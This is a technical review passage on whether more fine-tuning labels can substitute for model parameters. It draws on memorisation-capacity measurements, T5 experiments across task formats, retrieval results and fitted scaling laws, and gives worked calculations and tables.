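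Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model's abilities come mainly from pretraining and that fine-tuning trains the model to extract knowledge it already has. They warned that examples containing facts the model lacks may teach it to guess. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) partly supports this view. Its models answered knowledge questions best after fine-tuning on just 240 examples, and further examples often made them less accurate.

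Later distillation results suggested that a small model can gain more from a larger one than previously estimated, at least on a particular task. This was partly because the training data now often included the larger model's reasoning as well as its answers. In *Knowledge Distillation for LLM-Based Human Activity Recognition in Homes* (2026), small Qwen3 models learned from reasoning written by the 32-billion-parameter version. On one dataset, the 0.6-billion-parameter model's F1 score rose from 10.8 to 50.7 and the 1.7-billion-parameter model's from 12.4 to 52.7. Although these gains go well beyond style, the larger of the two models still scored higher, and both stayed below their teacher's 53.7.

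The number of times a model trains on its examples can matter more than the number of examples. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on long worked solutions. The model averaged 39% on difficult reasoning tests after 32 passes through 1,600 examples, but only 17% after one pass through 51,200, with the same number of training updates. Gudibande and colleagues made a single pass through their data, so they may have underestimated how much it could help. But 1,600 examples cannot contain much of the mathematics and science that such tests require, so the model must have learned most of it in pretraining, as supporters of a size limit would expect.

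### How many facts fit in a parameter

Measurements support the claim that a small model holds less. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on biographies of made-up people, with randomly chosen details such as birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. Because the details are random, a model can't work them out and has to store them. The researchers can therefore calculate how many bits it has stored, where one bit settles one yes-or-no question. There are about 2.1 × 10¹⁴ possible combinations of details, so each person takes log₂(2.1 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 47.6 bits, not counting the name.

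The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when training presented each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit when it presented each fact 100 times. The first figure hardly changed with the model's depth, its width or the kind of data. The main experiments stopped at about half a billion parameters, but the researchers extend the rule to 7 billion. The number of people a model can remember is then

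people = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 47.6

| | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity at 2 bits per parameter | 2 billion bits | 14 billion bits |
| People remembered, 1,000 presentations each | 42 million | 294 million |
| People remembered, 100 presentations each | 21 million | 147 million |

The larger model could store the facts about 100 million of these people, but the smaller one could not. Repeating the training data from 100 to 1,000 times doubles what a model stores, so it can make up for a factor of two in size, but not for a factor of seven.

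The quality of the pretraining text can matter more than model size. When seven-eighths of the text was junk and each useful fact appeared 100 times, the models' capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. A small model trained on clean text could therefore store more useful facts than a model seven times its size trained mostly on junk. Better data can reverse the ranking this way, but this applies to pretraining, which someone who only has labels to add cannot change.

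Later measurements give different constants but the same basic relationship. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random sequences and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, the two models in the table would hold 3.6 billion and 25.2 billion bits, still a ratio of one to seven.

*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on its larger datasets, counting all parameters, which is close to the 2024 figure. Basareh and colleagues looked for the narrowest model that could memorise a given set of facts perfectly. The necessary width (how many numbers the model uses to represent each token) grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. This doesn't break the limit, because every person or place in the data had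 its own token, and each token needs its own row in a table inside the model. For the largest dataset, that table made up 99% of all the parameters.

A small model still has room for the labels themselves. Suppose an office has 10,000 emails, each labelled with one of 50 categories. The labels contain at most 10,000 × log₂ 50 ≈ 56,000 bits, which would fit into about 28,000 parameters at 2 bits each, and DistilBERT has 66 million parameters. The storage limit matters when the right answer depends on many facts from pretraining, which is seldom the case when sorting email. If a small model falls behind on a task like that, the cause must be something else, such as weaker reading or reasoning.

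### A newer small model against an older large one

Training both models on the same labels is a fair test of size only if they are otherwise alike. A buyer may be choosing between a recent small model and a large one from a few years ago, and these also differ in pretraining data and methods. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026), a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 can match a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on common benchmarks. If both then train on the same labels, the equal-data argument is no reason to expect the older, larger one to do better.

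Knowledge of obscure facts, however, tracks model size closely. Li wrote 1,400 factual questions, ranging from common knowledge to details such as the founding year of a little-known institution. Across 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the logarithm of model size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores. Newer models did not score significantly higher than older ones of the same size. The estimated improvement was 0.13 percentage points a month, whereas the trend on general benchmarks would have predicted 1.29.

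A company that replaces its old 70-billion-parameter model with a new 7-billion-parameter one may find that the new model sorts email just as well but knows less about the company's more obscure suppliers. Training it on a few thousand labelled emails would not supply the missing knowledge unless the emails mentioned those suppliers.

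## The case that the task decides

Some researchers think extra labels can replace extra parameters when a task requires following a procedure, such as sorting email, but not when it requires stored facts, such as those about suppliers.

A procedure is a method that works on whatever the input contains, such as finding the due date on an invoice or ruling out unlikely answers. Each labelled example gives the model practice in the same method, so a few hundred can improve its answers on inputs it has never seen. Learning one fact doesn't teach the model other facts in this way. *It's All Training* (2026) gives the example that reading about elephants teaches a model nothing about giraffes. In Li's example, a model can guess that an institution was founded after 1500, but that leaves about 500 possible years, and reasoning can't identify the right one.

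### Twelve tasks and 7,680 models

The main evidence comes from Kirstain and colleagues, whose experiments went well beyond Natural Questions. They used 12 datasets, three in each of four formats:

- Classification: the model reads a text and picks a label from a small fixed set, such as "yes" or "no".
- Extractive question answering: the model gets a question and a passage, and finds the answer in the passage.
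- Multiple choice: the model gets a question and several candidate answers, but no passage.
- Open question answering: the model gets only the question and has to answer from memory.

They fine-tuned T5 at four sizes (77 million, 250 million, 800 million and 3 billion parameters) on 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 examples. They trained 7,680 models in all, using five random samples of each quantity and eight training settings for each sample. Even the largest quantity is modest, since SQuAD's annotators needed about a minute per question, and at that rate one person could produce 2,048 examples in just over four working days.

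Outside open question answering, more parameters and more labels both raised scores. T5-L, with 800 million parameters, roughly matched the 3-billion-parameter T5-XL when it had four times as many labels. With 2,048 labels to T5-XL's 512, it scored higher on three of the nine datasets, less than a point lower on three more, and 1.3 to 4.3 points lower on the multiple-choice ones. On open questions, the extra labels made little difference. T5-L's F1 score on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, was 17.7 with 32 labels and 17.1 with 2,048, while T5-XL scored 26.2 with 32.

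These results fall under comparison (b), where the small model has more labels. When both models had 2,048 labels, T5-XL won on all 12 datasets. So the view that the task decides gives no reason to expect a small model to win with equal labels. It predicts on which tasks a buyer can make up for a smaller model by collecting more labels than the larger one has.

### T5-L against GPT-3

Kirstain and colleagues also compared T5-L with published scores for GPT-3, which has over 200 times as many parameters. GPT-3 had up to 64 examples in its prompt but no fine-tuning.

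| Task | T5-L, 32 labels | T5-L, 128 | T5-L, 512 | T5-L, 2,048 | GPT-3, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (classification) | 68.2 | 72.9 | 79.1 | 86.3 | 72.9 |
| BoolQ (classification) | 65.0 | 77.0 | 82.5 | 85.4 | 77.5 |
| SQuAD 2 (extractive) | 39.4 | 55.3 | 70.5 | 78.9 | 69.8 |
| DROP (extractive) | 23.8 | 26.5 | 31.2 | 37.7 | 36.5 |
| Natural Questions (open) | 5.1 | 5.8 | 5.6 | 6.3 | 29.9 |
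| TriviaQA (open) | 12.0 | 11.5 | 12.1 | 10.7 | 71.2 |

The task in RTE is to decide whether one statement follows from another, and in BoolQ it is to answer yes-or-no questions about a passage. Many DROP questions need arithmetic as well as reading. The scores are accuracy for classification, F1 for the extractive tasks, and the percentage of exactly matching answers for the open ones.

With 512 labels, T5-L beat GPT-3 on RTE, BoolQ and SQuAD 2. It needed 2,048 labels to beat GPT-3 on DROP, and with that many it was still 60 points behind on TriviaQA.

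The wins fall under comparison (a), since GPT-3 had only a prompt. A current large model would also be much harder to beat than one from 2020. The losses are more informative, because the same small model, with the same number of labels, overtook GPT-3 at reading but did not improve on quiz questions.

### One set of questions in three formats

The 12 datasets differ not only in format but also in who wrote the questions, what subjects they cover, and what instructions the writers followed, any of which could affect how much extra labels help. Kirstain and colleagues therefore took one dataset, Natural Questions, and put it into three formats. They kept only questions whose answer is a named entity, such as a person or a place. For the multiple-choice version, they offered the right answer alongside other entities of the same type from the passage.

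Each cell below gives the F1 score with 32 labels, then with 2,048.

| Format | 77 million parameters | T5-L (800 million) | T5-XL (3 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive | 47.6 → 58.7 | 64.6 → 79.4 | 77.1 → 82.0 |
| Multiple choice | 14.5 → 52.5 | 55.2 → 70.3 | 64.2 → 75.4 |
| Open | 1.0 → 4.0 | 9.6 → 11.8 | 14.7 → 17.5 |

T5-L with 2,048 labels beats T5-XL with 32 labels in the extractive and multiple-choice versions, but not in the open one. This is the best evidence that the task decides whether extra labels can make up for a smaller model. The source questions and their answers are the same across versions, so differences in subject or in the annotators' habits can't explain the result.

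Even the small gains in the open version come partly from test answers that also appear in the training data. The 2,048-example training sets contain 11.7% of the test answers, compared with 8.5% for the original dataset, where extra labels helped less.

The researchers also tested the reverse conversion. They removed the options from the input in their three multiple-choice datasets, but still scored the model on which of the original options it gave the highest probability, so only the input changed. Without the options, extra labels no longer made much difference.

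To explain this, Kirstain and colleagues imagine asking a model for the capital of Micronesia. If the options are Rome, Tokyo, Yaren and Palikir, the model can rule out the two famous capitals and guess between the others. Elimination works on other multiple-choice questions too, so a model can learn it from a few hundred examples. Without the options, the model can answer only if it came across Palikir during training.

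This explanation is a hypothesis, and the formats don't cleanly separate procedure from knowledge. ARC-E, one of the multiple-choice datasets, consists of science questions with no passage, so a model presumably needs to know some science. T5-L still went from 42.9 with 32 labels to 72.6 with 2,048. Whether extra labels help seems to depend on whether the input contains the right answer, or a short list that includes it. But the open version of a question is also much harder, and extra labels might do little for any task where a model scores close to zero.

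### How much of the gain comes from size

Kirstain and colleagues summarised each task in one number, *I_m*, the relative importance of model size. They first fitted a straight-line formula to the 16 scores for the task:

score = α_m·x_m + α_d·x_d + b

Here x_m numbers the model sizes from 1 to 4, and x_d numbers the quantities of labels from 1 to 4. The coefficient α_m is then the gain from one step up in size (three to four times the parameters), and α_d is the gain from four times the labels. The importance of size is its share of the two:

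I_m = |α_m| / (|α_m| + |α_d|)

On SQuAD 2, a step up in size adds 10.3 points on average and a step up in labels adds 8.5, so size's share of the combined gain (I_m) is 10.3 / 18.8, or about 0.55. On TriviaQA, a step up in size adds 7.1 points and a step up in labels adds almost nothing, so I_m is above 0.99. Most of the tasks fall between 0.4 and 0.7, while the open tasks are at roughly 0.9 or above. Size therefore contributed more than labels even on many tasks where labels helped a great deal.

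For the three versions of Natural Questions, the same formula gives about 0.70 (extractive), 0.61 (multiple choice) and 0.84 (open). This order fits the view that the task decides, but the values differ less than those for separate datasets. I_m is also only a ratio, so it doesn't show whether the gains are large enough to be worth paying for.

### Beyond 2,048 labels

Scores on open questions don't stay flat if the number of labels keeps growing. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) fine-tuned the same T5 models on the full training set of Natural Questions, about 79,000 examples. T5-L then matched 27.3% of the answers exactly, compared with 6.3% in the experiments with 2,048 labels. The second-smallest T5 reached 25.7%, well above T5-XL with 2,048 labels, which had an F1 score of 16.0 and so an exact-match score no higher than that.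 More labels appeared to make up for fewer parameters on a task that depends on memory.

Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, offer an explanation for much of this. They found that 63.6% of the test answers in Natural Questions also occur in the training set, and that about a third of the test questions closely paraphrase a training question. They then split the scores of an 11-billion-parameter T5:

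| Test questions | Exact match |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase of a training question | 77.2 |
| New question, but the answer occurs in training | 22.2 |
| Neither question nor answer occurs in training | 9.4 |

A program that looked up the most similar training question and returned its answer scored 26.7% on the whole test, almost as much as T5-L.

So labels can teach a model facts, but mostly the facts they contain. That may be enough for a help desk whose customers keep asking the same few hundred questions. The larger model keeps its advantage on new questions, and also on the full test when every size trains on all the labels. T5-XL scored 29.5 on that test, and the 11-billion-parameter version scored 32.8.

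### Does the split hold for newer models?

T5 is several generations old, and repeating all 7,680 runs on current models would be expensive. The closest modern counterpart is a study of pretraining, *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (2025). Training takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of computation can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine levels of computation and looked for the best size at each level. The best models for knowledge questions were larger, and trained on less text, than the best models for writing code.

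Knowledge still needed more parameters than code when the researchers varied the training mix so that each made up the same share of the text. This suggests that the difference did not arise only because the original mix contained far more factual material than code. The researchers could run this test only at the lowest level of computation. They also used code to represent reasoning in general and studied pretraining text rather than labels, so the result may not apply to other kinds of reasoning or to labelled data.

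Extra computation doesn't seem to make up for a lack of parameters when a model has to store facts. Some large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and Li found that their total number of parameters predicts their recall of obscure facts better than the number used for each token. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) tested models that run the same layers several times before answering, and found that the repetition did not increase the number of facts they could store.

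The main counter-evidence comes from Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*. They had a language model devise ways to study a document, such as paraphrasing it or writing quiz questions about it, and then use them to write training text. They generated a trillion tokens from Wikipedia this way and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama on them. The resulting model, WikiExpert, beat a 405-billion-parameter Llama by 23.5 to 17.1 on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, but lost to it on Natural Questions (31.2 to 41.5) and TriviaQA (68.5 to 82.7).

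A small model can therefore learn enough facts to beat a much larger one on a suitable test. But WikiExpert was trained on 8 trillion tokens, including repeats and ordinary text, far more than an office could label. The larger Llama also had no such training.

In *AFCS*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extracted 312.7 million individual facts from Wikipedia, had a model write text around them, and trained two sizes of model on 20 billion tokens of that text. On PopQA, which asks about both popular and obscure subjects, the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 23.1% to 29.8%, just above the 29.2% that the 32-billion-parameter model scored without the extra training. With the same training, the larger model reached 37.2%, so it gained more than the smaller one and its lead grew.

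### Reasoning in several steps

Some tasks need both facts and a procedure. A model asked which of two suppliers has been in business longer must recall two founding years and compare them. Competition mathematics is closer to pure procedure, but the procedure is long, and a few hundred labelled answers are unlikely to teach it.

A small model can nevertheless become very good at it. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VibeThinker-3B*, compared their 3-billion-parameter model with DeepSeek V3.2, which has 671 billion:

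| Test | VibeThinker-3B | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 94.3 | 94.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 80.2 | 80.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 70.2 | 82.4 |

Xu and colleagues suggest that reasoning can be compressed into few parameters, while broad knowledge needs many. Their results partly support this. VibeThinker does fall behind larger models on the test that demands the most knowledge, but Qwen3.5-4B, which is only slightly larger than VibeThinker, scored 76.2 on it, so size can't be the whole explanation. VibeThinker's results in mathematics also came from more than labels, because its training combined solutions from stronger models with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and gets a reward for correct answers.

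Model size still seems to matter for reasoning, up to a point. In *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), reasoning improved mainly between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, while recall of knowledge kept improving in larger models. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) found that changes of less than a kilobyte could often bring a model close to the results of full fine-tuning, but this worked well only with reinforcement learning and on large models. Perhaps the large models already had most of the procedure and needed only a small change to use it, while a small model would have to learn it.

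In one case, a mid-sized model did best, which we could not have predicted from whether the task relied on a procedure or on stored facts. *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning* (2025) studied models that had to reason over a network of connected facts. The models performed best at a certain number of parameters, which depended on how complex the network was to search.

### What retrieval changes

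If a task needs facts that a small model lacks, a search system can supply them by finding passages that seem relevant to the question and adding them to the input. The model then has to read the answer instead of remembering it, which turns an open question into something like an extractive one. Kirstain and colleagues draw the same practical lesson from their results, that changing the format can make labels useful again.

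The effect can be large. Lewis and colleagues also tested Fusion-in-Decoder, a system that gives 100 retrieved documents to a T5 model about the size of T5-L. It scored 34.5 on the Natural Questions items with no overlap, compared with 9.4 for the 11-billion-parameter T5 answering from memory. Both models trained on essentially the same labels, though the larger one had about 10% more. The smaller model could also consult Wikipedia, so its higher score is not a clear case of the reversal that comparison (c) rarely produces.

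The larger model could use a search system too. *Less LLM, More Documents* (Ning, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Qwen3 models and 264 million web pages divided into 12 parts. On Natural Questions, a 4-billion-parameter model searching two parts beat an 8-billion-parameter model searching one, by 44.2 to 42.4. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, needed six parts to match a 1.7-billion-parameter model searching one. When the models all searched the same pages, the larger ones always did better, although with the full collection the 8-billion-parameter model led the 4-billion-parameter one by less than a point.

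Supplying the right passage narrows the gap between larger and smaller models but does not close it. *Asking Again and Again* (Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2024) tested whether repeating a question in the prompt improves the answer, and found no significant difference. Its scores for questions asked once also allow a comparison between Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and DeepSeek-V3 (685 billion). Each cell gives the percentage correct for Llama, then DeepSeek.

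| Dataset | From memory | With the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 38 / 47 | 67 / 73 |
| HotpotQA | 24 / 50 | 52 / 63 |
| SQuAD | 31 / 55 | 90 / 98 |

The gap shrinks on all three datasets. It remains widest on HotpotQA, where answering a question usually means combining several pieces of information.

In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) reports much worse results for small models. Given a passage that contained the answer, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 correctly answered only 14.6% of the questions it had previously got wrong. It also gave wrong answers to 42% of those it had got right from memory. The test was harsher than the one by Shaier and colleagues, partly because Pandey used compressed versions of the models and accepted only exact answers. Some of the passages may also have had little to do with the question, because Pandey selected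 them from a small sample of Wikipedia for containing the words of the answer. But dropping the 15% that seemed least relevant made almost no difference.

Real search systems also return irrelevant passages. *Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?* (2026) found that small models with good retrieval could approach larger systems on questions about research papers, but that long, cluttered inputs hurt small models more. Retrieval also worked less well on biomedical questions, which its document collection covered poorly.

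None of the models in Pandey's test had trained on the task, and labels can teach a procedure such as reading a passage. In the extractive version of Natural Questions, T5-L gained almost 15 points when its labels increased from 32 to 2,048. An office whose small model doesn't know its suppliers could therefore attach the supplier's record to each email and label a few hundred of these pairs to teach the model to use the record.

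## What scaling laws say about trading labels for parameters

In principle, an office could use a scaling law to work out how many extra labels would make up for choosing a model half the size, which it can't learn from any of these experiments. Researchers train models of many sizes on different amounts of data, fit a formula to the results, and solve it for the amount of data a small model needs to match a large one.

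Whether extra labels can make up for a model's smaller size depends heavily on the scaling law's formula. In the invented email example, they could do so only up to a point, because the small model's floor was higher than the large model's. Researchers have fitted some laws with a separate floor for each model size and others with a shared floor, and sometimes both kinds fit the same data almost equally well.

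The laws can't settle comparison (c). In each formula below, the error falls as the model grows, whatever the amount of data, so the larger model's advantage on equal data is built into the formulas. The laws give different answers for (b), in which the small model has more data than the large one.

### A floor that data cannot remove

The best-known law comes from pretraining. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens of text. They fitted an additive law:

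L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss (lower is better), N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The formula splits the loss into three parts. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because text is not perfectly predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss of the best possible model with N parameters. B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. With unlimited text, the last part vanishes, so the loss of a model with N parameters cannot fall below E + A/N^α.

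The crucial assumption is that B/D^β does not depend on N. Hoffmann and colleagues justify it by arguing from theory that the training method's rate of convergence should not depend on the number of parameters. If they are right, extra text lowers every model's loss by the same amount, so the gap in loss between two model sizes trained on the same text stays constant.

How much text would a 7-billion-parameter model need to match a 1-billion-parameter model trained on unlimited text? The answer depends on the constants in the scaling formula, and *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that the published ones were wrong. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 of the original results from the position and colour of dots in a published chart, and the published formula fitted them badly. This was partly because the original paper rounded β to 0.28, while a comment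 in its source file gave 0.2849. The rounding inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The fit was also bad because the fitting program had stopped too early, as one of the original researchers confirmed.

With the re-fitted constants, the calculation goes like this:

- The 1-billion-parameter model has a floor of 1.8172 + 482.01/(10⁹)^0.3478 ≈ 2.174.
- The 7-billion-parameter model has a floor of 1.8172 + 482.01/(7 × 10⁹)^0.3478 ≈ 1.999.
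- The larger model draws level when its data term has shrunk to the difference, so 2085.43/D^0.3658 ≈ 0.1756.
- Solving for D gives about 138 billion tokens.

The table repeats the calculation with the other available constants. Those in the last row come from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), which fitted them separately to C4, a collection of web text.

| Constants | A/N^α, 1 billion | A/N^α, 7 billion | Tokens the larger model needs |
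|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 0.354 | 0.183 | 1.2 trillion |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 0.360 | 0.186 | 690 billion |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, re-fitted | 0.357 | 0.182 | 138 billion |
| C4 fit | 0.349 | 0.176 | 143 billion |

The four fits nearly agree on the effect of size. Almost all of their disagreement comes from the data term, which changes the estimated number of tokens by a factor of nine. In the two better-supported rows, the estimate is about 140 billion tokens, or 20 per parameter. Under the re-fitted law, that is also the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of computation. So a 7-billion-parameter model trained at this ordinary ratio would already match anything a 1-billion-parameter model could achieve.

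Before that point, the smaller model can still keep up by training on more text, but the amount it needs grows very quickly. These figures use the re-fitted constants:

| Tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model | Tokens the 1-billion-parameter model needs to match it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 129 billion | 6 |
| 50 billion | 1.2 trillion | 25 |
| 100 billion | 41 trillion | 410 |
| 138 billion or more | No amount is enough | |

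A smaller model can therefore easily outperform a larger one that was trained on too little data. Hoffmann and colleagues demonstrated this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much computation as training Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, including by more than 7 points on MMLU, a set of exam questions. It also beat a model with 530 billion parameters.

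This is comparison (b) in pretraining. By the re-fitted law, Gopher would have matched Chinchilla if trained on about 540 billion tokens, still well under half of Chinchilla's total. That estimate extrapolates far beyond the 16-billion-parameter models used to fit the law, and the two models also differed slightly in other ways, such as the training algorithm.

### How far to trust the additive law

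Nobody can train on unlimited data, so researchers can only estimate a floor by extending a fitted curve. Over the measured range, a curve with a low floor and a slow decline can look almost the same as one with a higher floor and a faster decline.

*Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) fitted the additive law to four published sets of training runs with the standard method, then searched for other constants that fitted at least as well. When extrapolated to 300 times the computation of the largest run, these fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in how much computation they predicted a given loss would take. Part of this difference arose because the standard method did not find the best fit, but on artificial data, two fits within 1% of the best possible one still differed by a factor of 75.

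*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) likewise found that the additive law described the original experiments well, but that its predictions for larger runs got worse the further it was extrapolated. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) concludes, more reassuringly, that the original advice on dividing computation between parameters and text holds up. But that advice depends on how the two terms balance within an ordinary training run, and a law could get that balance right while estimating the floor incorrectly.

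Newer experiments also cast doubt on the assumption that extra data help every model equally. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of up to 1.4 billion parameters on between 100 and 400 million tokens, repeating the text as often as was useful. Cutting the text from 400 to 100 million tokens raised the loss of larger models more, whereas the additive law predicts the same increase for every model. A formula in which size and data interact fitted the results better, and *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) also found that the effects of size and data were not fully separable. If larger models gain more from extra text, giving a small model and a larger one the same extra text widens the gap between them.

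Applying these laws to labels requires further extrapolation, because D counts tokens of ordinary text, which pretraining usually goes through about once, whereas fine-tuning often repeats the same few thousand examples several times. *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026), which studies fine-tuning for search models, points out that laws for fresh data can't predict when a model will begin to overfit repeated examples. The additive law supports the general idea that a small model has its own floor, but an office can't use it to work out how many emails to label.

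### A price for each halving

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, studied labelled examples directly. They fine-tuned models with 1 to 16 billion parameters on English-German translation, English-Chinese translation and the summarization of news articles in four languages. They fitted a multiplicative law:

L = A/(N^α · D^β) + E

Here D is the number of labelled examples. Because model size and D are multiplied together, more of one can always make up for less of the other. E is the same for every model size, so a small model with enough labels can get as close to E as a large one.

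To find the price, let the larger model have N parameters and D labels, and let the smaller one have N/2 parameters and D′ labels. They reach the same loss when

(N/2)^α · D′^β = N^α · D^β

which gives

D′/D = 2^(α/β)

Halving the model's size therefore multiplies the number of labels it needs to match the larger model by a fixed factor, however many labels the larger model has. The factor is large when α is much bigger than β, meaning that size matters much more than data.

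It also depends on how much of the model the labels can change. Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter. LoRA, a popular method that uses fewer computing resources, freezes the model and adds a small correction to many of its weight matrices (the tables of numbers that hold most of the parameters). If a matrix W has m rows and n columns, LoRA replaces it with W + BA and trains only B, which has m rows and r columns, and A, which has r rows and n columns. Zhang and colleagues normally set r to 4, which added 0.19% to the parameters of their smallest model. Prompt tuning changes even less, training only a short block of numbers placed in front of the input.

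The table applies the formula to the exponents that Zhang and colleagues published. Each cell shows how many times more labels a model with half the parameters needs.

| Task | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Prompt tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-German translation | 11 | 22 | 230 |
| English-Chinese translation | 5 | 5,400 | 4 million |
| Summarization | 7 | 13 | 16 |

For English-German translation with full fine-tuning, α is 0.52 and β is 0.15, so a model half the size needs 2^(0.52/0.15) ≈ 11 times as much labelled data to match the larger one. If a 2-billion-parameter model has 100,000 translated sentences, a 1-billion-parameter model needs about 1.1 million, which is well within the dataset's 4.5 million. But the factor of 11 applies each time the model size is halved. To match an 8-billion-parameter model with 100,000 sentences, the 1-billion-parameter model would need 11 × 11 × 11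 times as many, or about 135 million, which is 30 times the whole dataset.

The larger numbers in the table are best read as "far too many". For LoRA on English-Chinese translation, β is only 0.025, so a small error in it changes the result greatly. Rounding in the two published exponents alone allows any value from about 4,000 to 7,400. Zhang and colleagues never gave LoRA more than 100,000 examples, so the effect of thousands of times as many is untested.

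The law's predictions were also least accurate in the same setting. Zhang and colleagues fitted it on models of up to 8 billion parameters and tested it on a 16-billion-parameter model, where its predictions for LoRA and prompt tuning on English-Chinese were far off. They attribute the errors to having only four model sizes to fit and to unstable pretraining of the largest model.

The law is also limited because it predicts perplexity, which is another way of expressing the loss, rather than output quality itself. Perplexity usually tracked quality scores closely, but for full fine-tuning on English-German translation the correlation across model sizes was −0.18, compared with −0.99 for LoRA on the same task. The figure of 11 may therefore not reflect how good the translations are. Translation and summarization also both stay close to a source text, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim that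 the law extends to more open-ended tasks.

Most important for the question of a floor, the evidence for multiplying instead of adding is thin. Zhang and colleagues fitted both forms and measured how far each missed on the runs they had held back:

| Task | Average miss, multiplicative | Average miss, additive |
|---|---|---|
| English-German translation | 0.0048 | 0.0079 |
| English-Chinese translation | 0.018 | 0.022 |
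| Summarization | 0.014 | 0.013 |

The multiplicative law did slightly better than the other form on translation and slightly worse on summarization. The two forms differ more when the larger model has enough labels. Under the multiplicative law, which gives models of all sizes the same floor on loss, a smaller model could still match the larger one with many more labels. Under the other form, no number of labels would be enough. A common floor can't hold for every size, since a model with a few thousand parameters would never translate well on any number of examples. Within the measured range, though, the small models' own floors may have been too far below the observed losses to detect.

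A more recent result favours the multiplicative form for fine-tuning. When O'Neill and colleagues tripled the number of examples, the loss fell by about 20% on one dataset and about 8% on the other, with nearly the same percentage at all three model sizes. A multiplicative law with a small E predicts this. Because the smaller models started with a higher loss, they gained more in absolute terms, the reverse of what Xu and colleagues found in pretraining. One possible explanation is that large models already have much of the necessary skill when fine-tuning begins, while in pretraining they start with none and need a lot of text to use their capacity. But O'Neill and colleagues tested too narrow a range of sizes and data to establish a general law.

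### A floor that larger models reach sooner

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) covers the widest range of label counts, from 32 to one million, and 20 models from five families. Wu and Wei trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity while it processes a text. A company might use one to flag harmful requests. The labels affect only the probe, because the model is not fine-tuned.

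One of Wu and Wei's six tasks was to tell true statements from false ones. The statements came in pairs that differed only in the answer, such as whether a certain person served in the United States Army or the Marine Corps. They measured the error as the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen false statement above a randomly chosen true one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 0.

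They built the law from what they saw in seven Qwen2.5 models, using a probe that reads every layer of the model:

1. With a million labels, the error fell steadily with size. They took this as the floor and fitted floor = 0.147/N^0.216, with N in billions of parameters. Each doubling of the model lowers the floor by about 14%.
2. With no labels, every probe starts at 0.5. They tried six formulas for how the error falls from there to the floor. The best of those with a single constant was one in which the share of the distance still to cover is D₀/(D₀ + D). D is the number of labels and D₀ is the number at which the probe is halfway.
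3. The halfway point fell from about 8,200 labels for the smallest model to 240 for the largest, roughly in line with 1/√N. They therefore set D₀ = 3,427/√N.

Putting these together gives

error = floor + (0.5 − floor) · 3,427/(3,427 + D·√N)

A larger model therefore has a lower floor and approaches it faster. The table shows the formula's results for the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models, which have 0.49 billion and 72.7 billion parameters.

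| Labels | Error, 0.5 billion | Error, 72 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.075 |
| 100,000 | 0.19 | 0.060 |
| Unlimited | 0.17 | 0.058 |

The large model needs about 1,170 labels to match the small model's floor of 0.171. If it has more than that, the small model cannot match it with any number of labels.

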